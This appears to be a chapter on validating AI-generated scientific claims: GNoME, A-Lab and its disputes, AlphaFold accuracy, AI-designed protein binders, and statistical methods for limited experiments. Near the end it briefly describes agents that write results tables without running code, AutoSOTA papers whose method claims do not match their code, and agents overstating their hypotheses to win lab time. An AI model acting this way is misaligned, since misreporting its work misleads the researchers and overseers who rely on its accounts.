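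The best-known use of DFT to check AI predictions is in the work on GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated more than a billion candidate structures by modifying known crystals. The networks estimated each candidate's energy, and the team ran DFT on the most promising ones and used the results to train the networks for the next round. Over six rounds, the hit rate rose from under 6% to over 80%. When the networks used only chemical formulas, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

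A "hit" here is a crystal that is also stable according to DFT when compared with the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials. The 80% therefore measures how well the networks predict DFT results, and it involved no laboratory tests.

The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. But the new structures also compete with one another, and only 381,000 were still on the convex hull once the team had added them all. Together with the older crystals still on the hull, they brought the total to 421,000, up from 48,000. GNoME's structures displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable, and Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that later discoveries could displace theirs too. A crystal's calculated stability therefore depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched for competing structures.

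As a further check, the team recalculated some of the crystals with r²SCAN. Of those with two or three elements, 84% stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on the peculiarities of PBE. It does not address the other weaknesses, because the second calculation also treats every atom as fixed in place at absolute zero.

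They also looked for GNoME's crystals among those that experimenters had made independently, and found 736 matches. These are real confirmations, and chemists didn't need to know about GNoME to provide them. However, nobody had tried to make most of the other crystals, so 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate. Like newly measured proteins, the matches are not a random sample, because chemists tend to attempt compounds they expect to be able to make.

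Google DeepMind (2023) accurately told the public that it was contributing 380,000 materials "that we predict to be stable". The paper's abstract describes the result less carefully, as an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined that second phrase. They looked for predicted compounds that were novel, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. Some of the problems are obvious to a chemist. They counted nearly 42,000 entries containing radioactive elements, about 11% of the database. More than 6,700 of these contain actinium, which is so rare that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Another entry, TbSmF₃₀, has far more fluorine than its metals could hold under the usual rules of valence, and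 much of that fluorine is present in the crystal as separate F₂ molecules.

Cheetham and Seshadri also object more generally to how GNoME's structures order similar ions. In its TbSmSeO₂, terbium and samarium ions occupy separate sets of sites. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random. Such artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, and there are signs of it across the whole database. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's crystals all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. Among experimentally known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1%.

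They then picked ten entries at random and found a corresponding known structure for each, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, and this result would not be very surprising even if a quarter of the database had no known counterpart. The finding also casts more doubt on whether the entries are new than on whether they are correct. Putting a new combination of elements in a familiar structure is a good application of known chemistry, and the chemists called one of the ten impressive. The predicted ordering of the atoms is a more serious problem, because it suggests that many of the exact crystals in the database will never form, even if disordered versions of them do.

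GNoME's list includes 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries. Merchant and colleagues selected them with computational filters, so their usefulness is also a prediction.

### A-Lab reads its own X-ray patterns

A second paper, published the same day in 2023, appeared to supply the missing experiments. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had attempted 58 predicted compounds and made 41 "novel compounds" in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The paper has since changed in several ways, including its title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

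For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, held them at high temperature for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the results to choose new ingredients or temperatures. This continued until a recipe worked or none were left.

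Everything then depends on recognising the product. X-rays reflect strongly from a crystal only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the spacing between layers of atoms, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The positions of the peaks reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. A neural network compared each scan with simulated patterns to identify the substances in the sample. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts the details of a proposed mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

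A-Lab had no measured X-ray diffraction patterns for its targets, so it used patterns calculated from DFT structures. Szymanski and colleagues compared 11,519 calculated structures with measured ones and found that DFT overestimated volume by 4.32% on average. By Bragg's law, an error of that size moves a peak at 30° (2θ) by about 0.4°, which is enough to confuse one substance with another. A learned correction reduced the average volume error to 1.78% on test structures. The team trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, with a reward for reducing the numerical misfit between the calculated and measured patterns.

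### Whether the products were the predicted crystals

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products, 41 from A-Lab and two that people had finished by hand. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

They studied 36 of the products in most detail, leaving aside seven in which the target made up less than half of the sample. In 18 of the 36, the calculated pattern fitted the data too poorly to prove anything. In eight, the fit used a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already known. The most common problem, in 24 cases, was the one Cheetham and Seshadri had noticed in GNoME. The target was an ordered version of a disordered compound, and the data did not show that the atoms were ordered.

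Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two finished by hand, illustrates the argument. If the magnesium and nickel were ordered as predicted, the pattern would have an extra peak near 21.1°, but that peak was absent. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the size of the repeating unit changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for an ordinary mixture of three magnesium atoms to one nickel atom.

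For other targets, A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have shown whether the product was the predicted ordered compound or a disordered one. Ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differs from a known disordered compound mainly by a peak at 9.3°, and the scans started at 10°. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ hardly changes if the two swap places. The disordered form of that compound belongs to the same family as the pigment Naples yellow.

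The underlying mistake was to check only whether the target material fitted the data. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers who claim a new material have to show that it fits better than the known materials that could have formed instead. No measure of misfit can show this alone, because the absence of a small peak may barely change the score but still rule out the predicted structure.

Their conclusion is slightly too strong in places. They lacked A-Lab's raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they say their alternative fits are not definitive. Showing that a known compound fits equally well removes the evidence for the new one but does not prove that the new one is absent. Their argument about Mg₃NiO₄ is stronger because the data contradict the prediction. By their count, A-Lab had correctly made three of 58 targets (5%), and all three were already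 known.

### The replies and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder's group, which built A-Lab, conceded that the system did not meet human standards but said it "offers a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The group also said the compounds had been new to A-Lab. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues repeated that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data and refitted the other patterns by hand.

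| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---:|---:|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not obtained | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate for targets | 71% | 63% |
| Success rate for recipes | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

For each of the 36, the team could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This analysis deserves more weight than fits to published graphs because it used the original data and reviewers checked it. But the corrected claim is weaker. Szymanski and colleagues now count a target as made if the product is either an ordered or a partly disordered version of it, and that definition accounts for much of the gap between their 63% and the critics' 5%. They also note that many samples contain prominent by-products, and that earlier papers had described the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

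*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, still gives the old figure of 41 new compounds for A-Lab.

Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow, and people later completed two of these by regrinding the powder or heating it further. In one case an ingredient evaporated, and in another the product melted and cooled into a glass. One target was never predicted to be fully stable. For the remaining three, the team suspects that the calculations were wrong. For example, every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT places it 120 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull. The target looked stable because the calculation underestimated the stability of this competing compound.

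The corrected paper still concludes that calculations can effectively identify compounds that a laboratory can make. The experiment was not well designed to show this, because all 57 targets were on the hull or within 10 millielectronvolts per atom of it. Within that range, there was no clear relation between calculated stability and success. To measure how much the calculations help, A-Lab would also have had to attempt some compounds ruled out by the DFT calculations.

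Newer AI systems may be better at interpreting measurements. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's test of a drug-like molecule. Claude put the sample's purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. It also reported that four peaks probably came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which would make such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had independently run the same test. Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. This was one routine sample, much easier to analyze than a mixture of unknown powders, but Claude proposed a test that could distinguish between two explanations, which A-Lab's analysis lacked.

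### AlphaFold against density maps

The usual experimental evidence for a protein's structure is a map of electron density, which researchers calculate from X-ray measurements of a crystal. They then build a model of the atoms to fit the map. Comparing an AlphaFold prediction with a finished model can be misleading, because the model reflects choices made by the person who built it. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared predictions directly with 102 maps that they had produced without relying on the published models.

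Many predictions matched their maps closely, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Some predictions had the right parts in the wrong relative positions, and others had local errors in the protein's backbone or side chains. The typical distance between matching backbone atoms in the predicted and published structures was 1.0 ångström. Some of this difference is natural variation, since two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms typically differ by 0.6 ångström.

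AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. Google DeepMind says that researchers value the system partly for these scores, which help them decide when to use another method. Low-scoring regions are much less accurate, but even among the parts with scores above 90, Terwilliger's team found serious errors in about 10%. A biologist who wants to know a protein's overall shape can usually accept that risk, but a chemist designing a drug to fit a particular pocket should be more cautious, because the pocket may be in that 10%. The predictions also left out bound molecules and other surroundings that can change a protein's shape, so the scores did not reflect their effects.

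### Proteins designed to bind

Designing a new protein is a harder test than predicting the shape of a natural one, and many designs can be checked fairly cheaply. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, had designed small proteins to attach to 15 target proteins. The models chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available protein-design programs and selected the final designs, with no scientific guidance after the initial instructions. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

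Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, a hit rate of about 27%. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. When each model worked on many targets at once, Opus 4.8 had a hit rate of 22.6% and Mythos Preview 26.7%. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10–15%, based on a public collection of designs, but the comparison is loose because the collection covers other targets. The comparison is more direct for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, because an earlier public competition used the same target. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40% on RBX1, compared with 3.7% for the competition's entrants.

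The average hit rate was 27%, but rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. None of 90 designs was confirmed to bind maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to attach to. Opus 4.8 succeeded with TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, while the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Most of the 15 targets were also standard ones that protein designers have studied extensively. Someone with a new target therefore can't assume a 27% hit rate, or that the model with the higher average will do better on that target.

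Binding is a matter of degree. Chemists measure it with the dissociation constant, K_D, which is lower for tighter binding. If the binder is plentiful and has a concentration c, the share of target molecules that are occupied is

c / (c + K_D)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target, but one with a K_D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies only 1%. The first would narrowly miss Anthropic's threshold for high affinity, and the second would still count as a binder. The campaign produced high-affinity binders for at least six targets.

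The companies measured whether the designs bound and how tightly, but not their biological effects. Drugs such as Humira work by blocking TNFα, and a protein could attach to TNFα without blocking it. It could also fail as a drug for many other reasons, and Anthropic describes a high-affinity binder as only the first step towards a drug. Anthropic sells the models it was testing, but it left the measurements to others and published the designs and data, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

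### What a hit rate refers to

These projects report their results in the same form, as a percentage of successes, but the percentages measure different things.

| Project | Hit rate | What counted as a hit | Which cases |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GNoME | over 80% | DFT agreed that the crystal was stable | Structures the networks had selected |
| A-Lab | 63% | The X-ray pattern required the target, ordered or not | 57 compounds that tolerate air |
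| Claude's binders | 27% | The design attached to its target | 1,320 designs for 15 targets |

The first two figures can't be multiplied to show that a laboratory could make about half of the crystals GNoME selects, because A-Lab's targets were not a random sample of GNoME's. Szymanski and colleagues started from the Materials Project and excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, compounds of only two elements, and whole classes such as sulfides, which left 432 candidates. Requiring stability in air cut them to 146, and the team chose 57 for which it could easily get the ingredients. A-Lab's 63% therefore can't be used to estimate how many of GNoME's thousands of compounds of actinium, a radioactive element, could be made.

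Success rates also depend on whether they count targets or attempts. A-Lab succeeded with 63% of its targets but 30% of its recipes, and Claude with 93% of its targets but 27% of its designs. The higher figure matters to someone who needs a single success and can afford many attempts, while the lower one is better for estimating the cost of each attempt. Leaving out inconclusive tests can also change a rate. Anthropic started with 16 targets and left one out because that protein clumped together and stuck to other things. A-Lab kept its four inconclusive compounds in the total, and leaving them out would have raised its rate from 63% to 68%.

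The wording of a claim therefore needs as much care as its numbers. In GNoME's case, "stable" means stable according to DFT at absolute zero, relative to the competing materials known at the time. "Synthesised" requires a sample and a measurement that excludes the likely alternatives, and "new" requires a search for earlier reports, including reports of disordered versions. "Binds" requires a binding test. "Works" requires a test of the intended use, such as carrying lithium ions through a battery or stopping inflammation in a patient, and none of these three projects carried out such a test.

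## Drawing conclusions from a small number of experiments

A laboratory that can afford only 60 tests can still estimate the failure rate among thousands of predictions if it chooses the 60 at random. If 5% of all the predictions were wrong, the chance of picking none of the wrong ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if all 60 pass, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

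By the rule of three, if n random tests produce no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. If a surgeon has performed a new operation 60 times without a death, a death rate of almost 5% is still consistent with that record.

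The upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of tests and hardly at all on the number of predictions. Sixty random tests without a failure set the limit at 5%, whether the predictions cover 2,000 crystals or 200 million protein structures. If one of the 60 tests fails, the limit rises to about 8%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, which would cost $30 million at $100,000 per test.

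Inconclusive tests also weaken the conclusion. If ten of the 60 proteins do not crystallise, the laboratory cannot simply replace them with ten easier ones, because the predictions for all ten might be wrong. That would be a 17% failure rate in the original sample.

### Why the most promising candidates mislead

Laboratories rarely choose candidates at random, because they would rather spend their money on those likely to work. If the 60 highest-scoring crystals all turn out to be real, that is evidence that high-scoring predictions are reliable, but most of the other predictions could still be wrong.

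Scientists can also make the opposite mistake of applying an average over all cases to the few they have picked out. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, give an example from a search for HIV drugs in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They used conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers for each molecule and guarantees that the set contains the truth for a chosen share of molecules. Here the set was usually either "active" or "active or inactive". With the share set at 90%, the guarantee held, but about 80% of the molecules labelled only "active" were in fact inactive. With the share set at 99%, more than 35% of them were still inactive.

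A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be true. Among 1,000 molecules, a 90% guarantee allows 100 wrong answers. Suppose the method labels 125 molecules "active" and gives the other 875 the non-committal answer, which is never wrong. All 100 errors can then fall among the 125 labeled active, an error rate of 80%. As with the hypothetical filter described earlier, the error rate can be low over all candidates but high among those selected.

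### Correcting many predictions with a few tests

A random sample becomes more useful if scientists combine it with the model's predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average prediction for the untested cases and correct it by the average error on the tested ones:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first sum covers the N untested cases, and f(X̃ᵢ) is the model's prediction for one of them. The second covers the n tested cases, where Yᵢ is the measured result and f(Xᵢ) is what the model predicted. The 95% interval is

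estimate ± 1.96 √(s²/n + t²/N)

where s is the standard deviation of the errors on the tested cases and t is that of the predictions on the untested ones.

Suppose a model gives 10,000 untested molecules an average probability of 0.30 of binding to a target. A laboratory tests another 100, chosen at random from the same collection, and 18 bind. The model also gave those 100 an average of 0.30, so the correction is −0.12 and the estimate is 0.18. The results below assume that s is 0.25 and t is 0.3.

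| Evidence used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 predictions alone | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| 100 tests alone | 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Predictions corrected by the tests | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

The predictions alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value, and adding more predictions would narrow it without moving it to the right one. The tests alone give a valid but wide interval. The laboratory would need about 230 tests to make that interval as narrow as the corrected one. If each test costs $100,000, using the predictions would save about $13 million.

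The saving depends on the model's errors varying less than the results themselves. The correction completely removes a constant error, such as the model being too optimistic by the same amount every time. But if the predictions were unrelated to the results, using them would add noise and widen the interval to about 0.08 to 0.28, which is worse than ignoring them. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a weight estimated from the data. Useless predictions get a weight near zero, so the estimate then relies on the tests.

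Two conditions matter more than the quality of the model. The tested and untested cases must come from the same population, and the model must not have been trained on the tested ones. A model usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so a correction based on the training data would be too small. The second condition is hard to meet for a laboratory with only 100 results and no existing model, since it needs the same results for both training and checking. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposes training a model on most of the results, measuring its errors on the rest, and repeating this until every result has been used for checking. This gives narrower intervals than permanently setting aside some of the results for training.

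These methods can also estimate medians and the strength of a relation between two quantities. A biologist could therefore use thousands of uncertain protein structures to support a general claim, such as that a certain chemical modification is more common in flexible regions, without trusting any one structure. But an estimate that 18% of the 10,000 molecules will bind does not identify which ones will.

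### Choosing a shortlist with a limited error rate

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès developed, produces a list of candidates while limiting its false discovery rate. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*, set out the steps for chemists. The laboratory first tests n molecules, and a model trained on other data scores both these and the m untested candidates. In the version they recommend, each candidate then gets a p-value:

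p = (1 + number of tested failures that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that few of the molecules known to fail scored as well as this candidate. The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. The laboratory ranks the candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest and finds the largest k for which

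m × p₍ₖ₎ / k ≤ q

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th p-value on the list and q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It selects the first k candidates.

Suppose there are 499 tested molecules and 500 candidates, and q, the limit on the expected share of failures, is 20%. If seven tested failures scored at least as high as the 50th candidate, that candidate's p-value is (7 + 1)/500, or 0.016. The two groups are alike and almost equal in size, so about eight of the top 50 candidates probably fail, or 16%, which is within the limit. If 12 tested failures scored at least as high as the 60th candidate, the expected share of failures would be 13/60, or about 22%, which is over the limit. The list therefore ends somewhere between the 50th and 60th candidates, unless a longer list meets the limit again.

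The guarantee holds for any model, including one nobody can interpret. A poor model leads to a short or empty list, because many known failures score as high as the candidates. But q limits the average proportion of false discoveries over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a single list may contain a higher proportion.

A laboratory with few tests also cannot select a short list of candidates. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with 100 tests, 1,000 candidates and a 10% limit on the average share of false selections, the laboratory must select at least 100 candidates or none. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) examines this constraint when successes are rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 candidates work, at least half of any list must be false. The average can then stay below 10% only if the procedure selects nothing at least four times out of five.

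The main assumption is that tested and untested molecules are exchangeable, meaning that if the two groups were shuffled together, no one could tell which group a molecule came from. Bai and colleagues point out that this is true if the laboratory draws both groups at random from the same pool. Chemists usually test their favourites first, which violates the assumption.

### Combining successive tests of one hypothesis

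All these methods need a large pool of similar cases, but a research agent may propose only one hypothesis, such as that a particular gene regulates a particular immune signal. Scientists can still derive several consequences from it and test them one after another, but knowing when to stop is difficult. Five independent tests of a false hypothesis, each with a 10% chance of a false positive, have a 41% chance of producing at least one positive result.

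*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of language-model agents that deals with this by using e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the uninteresting possibility, here that the gene does not regulate the signal.

An e-value can be thought of as the money a gambler holds after betting against the null hypothesis. The gambler stakes $1 on the first test, at odds that are fair if the null is true, then stakes whatever they have on the next test. If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. Reaching $10 is therefore good evidence against the null, even if nobody fixed the number of bets beforehand.

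POPPER converts the p-value from each test into an e-value with the formula

e = κ·p^(κ−1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false positive. For α = 10%, the product must reach 10. In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The published figures fit κ = ½.

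| What the agent looked for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Similar patterns of activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Inherited variants that affect both ZAP70's activity and the pathway | none given | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare ZAP70 variants linked to related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

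The final product matches the published one if the third test, which has no reported p-value, counts as 0.5. The first test found nothing, which halved the product. Several such results in a row therefore make a hypothesis harder to accept later.

In POPPER, one agent designs each test, and another writes and runs the code. The designer sees the names of tables and columns but not the data, so it cannot choose a test for its favourable result. A separate check rejects tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the scientist's hypothesis. If it cannot do so, the scientist's hypothesis remains unconfirmed but has not been shown to be false.

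To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the data to remove any real relation. With the permitted false positive rate set at 10%, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the resulting false hypotheses on three sets of problems. They count 10.3% as meeting the target because it is within one standard deviation. POPPER also accepted 58–64% of the true hypotheses. A traditional way of combining p-values accepted more of the true hypotheses, but also 17–31% of the false ones. Without the relevance check, POPPER's false positive rate rose to between 13% and 34%.

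Nine computational biologists, all with doctorates or working towards them, tried one set of the problems given to POPPER. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast as they were and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. There was no significant difference in accuracy, but a comparison with only nine people could easily have missed one. POPPER's results depended heavily on the language model it used. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. The main version used Claude Sonnet 3.5 and failed most often by misinterpreting a p-value. Current models are much stronger and probably make that mistake less often.

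POPPER's other main limitation, which a better model would not remove, is that it analysed existing data sets. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out that its "experiments" were statistical analyses and that nobody had yet connected it to a laboratory. Shuffling the columns removes accidental and indirect relations along with causal ones. The measured error rate therefore shows how often POPPER mistakes noise for a real relation, but not how often it mistakes a real correlation for a cause. For example, two genes may be active in the same tissues because a third gene controls both, and every test of that pattern would then support the wrong hypothesis. The guarantee also requires that the language model learned nothing from the data it is testing, which is hard to ensure with public databases that many papers discuss.

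Even if POPPER accepts only 10% of false hypotheses, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on how many of the agent's hypotheses are true to begin with. If one in ten is true and POPPER accepts 60% of the true ones, only 40% of those it accepts are true.

### Deciding which experiment to run

With a limited budget, the choice of experiment can matter as much as the analysis. One way to choose is to calculate the expected value of information:

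value = average best payoff after seeing the result − best payoff without it

Suppose a drug has an 18% chance of working. Developing it costs $10 million and brings in $40 million if it works. Without further evidence, the company should abandon it, because the expected revenue of $7.2 million is less than the development cost. Suppose a test comes out positive for 90% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The company would develop the drug only after a positive result, which has a 24.4% chance. The chance that the drug both tests positive and works is 16.2%. The expected profit before paying for the test is therefore 0.162 × $40 million − 0.244 × $10 million, or about $4 million, so the test is worth running at any price below that.

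The same test is worth nothing if the drug has a 0.1% chance of working, because even a positive result would not justify development. It is also worth nothing if the chance is 95%, because the company should go ahead even after a negative result. An experiment has value in this sense only if some possible result would change what people do.

In basic research there may be no obvious payoff to calculate. Bayesian experimental design, which goes back to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, instead chooses the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most:

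expected information = H(before) − average H(after)

Here H is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th hypothesis. With two equally likely hypotheses, H is 1 bit.

| Chance of a positive result if A is true | If B is true | Expected information |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |

The first experiment will probably succeed, but it is useless for choosing between A and B. The third is worth about 18 times as much as the second. These calculations are only as reliable as the list of hypotheses and the probabilities assigned to them. If A and B are both wrong, the experiment that best separates them may provide no evidence about the right answer.

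Results from experiments chosen because they were informative can't be used directly in a calculation that assumes random sampling. Researchers could split the budget, choosing some tests at random to measure the model's accuracy and the rest for what they might reveal. Or they could give every candidate a known chance of selection. If promising candidates have a 10% chance and others have a 1% chance, counting each result from the second group ten times as heavily restores a fair average, though usually a less precise one.

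Researchers proposed several ways in 2026 to divide laboratory time among AI-generated hypotheses. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents compare hypotheses by how much a test would reveal, its value to society, its cost and whether anyone can carry it out. Testing would move from computation to small studies to full-scale ones, with no large commitment until the evidence justifies it. The paper also proposes markets where agents trade data, including records of failed experiments, at prices that reflect how much uncertainty the data would remove.

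A market for data from failed experiments could save a lot of money, since companies now repeat one another's unpublished failures. Pricing the data would be difficult because, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, its value is very hard to judge before anyone has seen it. Some scientific benefits also can't be reduced to money. An agent competing for laboratory time would have a reason to overstate how likely its hypothesis is to be right, so someone would need to track how accurate its past estimates were.

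Zitnik and her co-authors propose a simpler division of work for biomedicine. Scientists would choose the experiments, while AI would link each result to the hypothesis behind it and keep reviewing the hypotheses as evidence accumulated. Other work addresses laboratories that have room to test a fixed number of candidates. Ordinary conformal selection requires the laboratory to set q in advance and accept a list of whatever length results. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) uses e-values to produce a series of lists, each with its own estimate of the share of candidates that are false. A laboratory with 50 places can look at the results and then pick a list of at least 50. Even with this late choice, the actual share of false candidates divided by the estimated share is guaranteed to average at most 1.

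### Predictions unlike anything tested

New candidates often differ from the tested ones, since the search is usually meant to find something different. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens in drug discovery. In covariate shift, the new molecules have different structures. In label shift, they have different values of the property that chemists care about, for example because a project has started looking for exceptionally potent drugs.

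A difference in the success rate alone can ruin a guarantee. Conformal selection compares each candidate with the tested failures, so if an old data set contains few failures, the p-values come out too low. Choi shows that in large samples the false discovery rate can reach

r × min(1, q/s)

where s is the share of failures among the tested molecules and r is their share in the new pool. If 20% of the tested molecules failed but 80% of the new ones will, a limit of 10% can allow a rate of 40%. Old data sets often do contain too many successes, because chemists kept working on what succeeded. The remedy is to test a random sample from the new pool and use that for comparison.

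Changes in molecular structure cause similar trouble. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) trained a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, then applied it to 832 molecules whose scaffolds, the ring structures at their core, were absent from the training data. They ran conformal selection with a limit of 20%, comparing these molecules first with tested molecules that had familiar scaffolds and then with tested molecules that had new ones.

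| Tested molecules used for comparison | False discovery rate | Average number selected |
|---|---:|---:|
| 441 with familiar scaffolds | 30% | 45 |
| 428 with new scaffolds | 16.5% | 16 |

The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so few of the molecules that failed testing there had high scores, and the new candidates looked better than they were. Using new scaffolds solved the problem but required 428 measurements of the kind scientists hope to avoid. Even then, the procedure selected nothing in a third of the runs. It also ranked the molecules no better than the model's own predictions did, so its contribution was to show where in the ranking to stop selecting.

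The model's uncertainty was not a good warning either. When Srivastava and Kassetty discarded the fifth of the molecules with the most uncertain predictions before choosing the best 124, the share of hits fell slightly, from 61.5% to 59.1%. The model tended to be uncertain where similar training molecules had given varied results, which had little to do with how unfamiliar a molecule was. The study used one type of model and ran conformal selection on only one property. For a second property, whether a molecule can enter the brain, it tested conformal prediction, and the prediction sets contained the right answer more often than the 90% target even when the comparison molecules had familiar scaffolds. Still, a laboratory cannot assume that a model's predictions will be most uncertain for the most unfamiliar molecules.

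If the tested set contains at least a few molecules like the new ones, statisticians can give extra weight to the results for those molecules. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) shows that guarantees of this kind remain exact when the right weights are known. Researchers usually have to estimate the weights, and the guarantees then hold only approximately, in large samples. Weighting is impossible if none of the tested molecules resemble the new ones.

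New principles often go beyond the tested cases. Suppose an AI system proposes a rule about the hardness of crystals, and 300 randomly chosen crystals all obey it at ordinary pressure. The rule of three limits exceptions to about 1% of such crystals at that pressure. It sets no limit at the pressures inside a planet, however many more crystals a laboratory tests at ordinary pressure. Scientists need a physical reason to expect the same behaviour there, or a measurement at high pressure. If a rival rule predicts something different at high pressure, one good measurement there could be more informative than another 300 at ordinary pressure.

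## Reruns and audits of AI-written analyses

Many AI-generated conclusions need no new measurements because an agent reaches them by analysing existing data. Anyone with the agent's code and data can rerun the analysis, often using only some computing time. If the rerun gives the same number, the number did come from that code and data. This check is useful because an agent can write a convincing table of results without running anything. But the rerun repeats any mistakes in the code and data, so it cannot show that the conclusion is true.

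A rerun may reproduce a paper's results without showing that the paper describes its method correctly. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects by AutoSOTA, an agent that tries to improve on published machine-learning results. They could not check 92 of them, usually because a data set or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, 33 gave the reported numbers when rerun, but in eight of those the code did not match the paper's claims. One of the 96 papers credited its better estimates of a treatment's effect to a particular technique, but the code used a different one, so a rerun could confirm the improvement and still leave readers with the wrong explanation for it.

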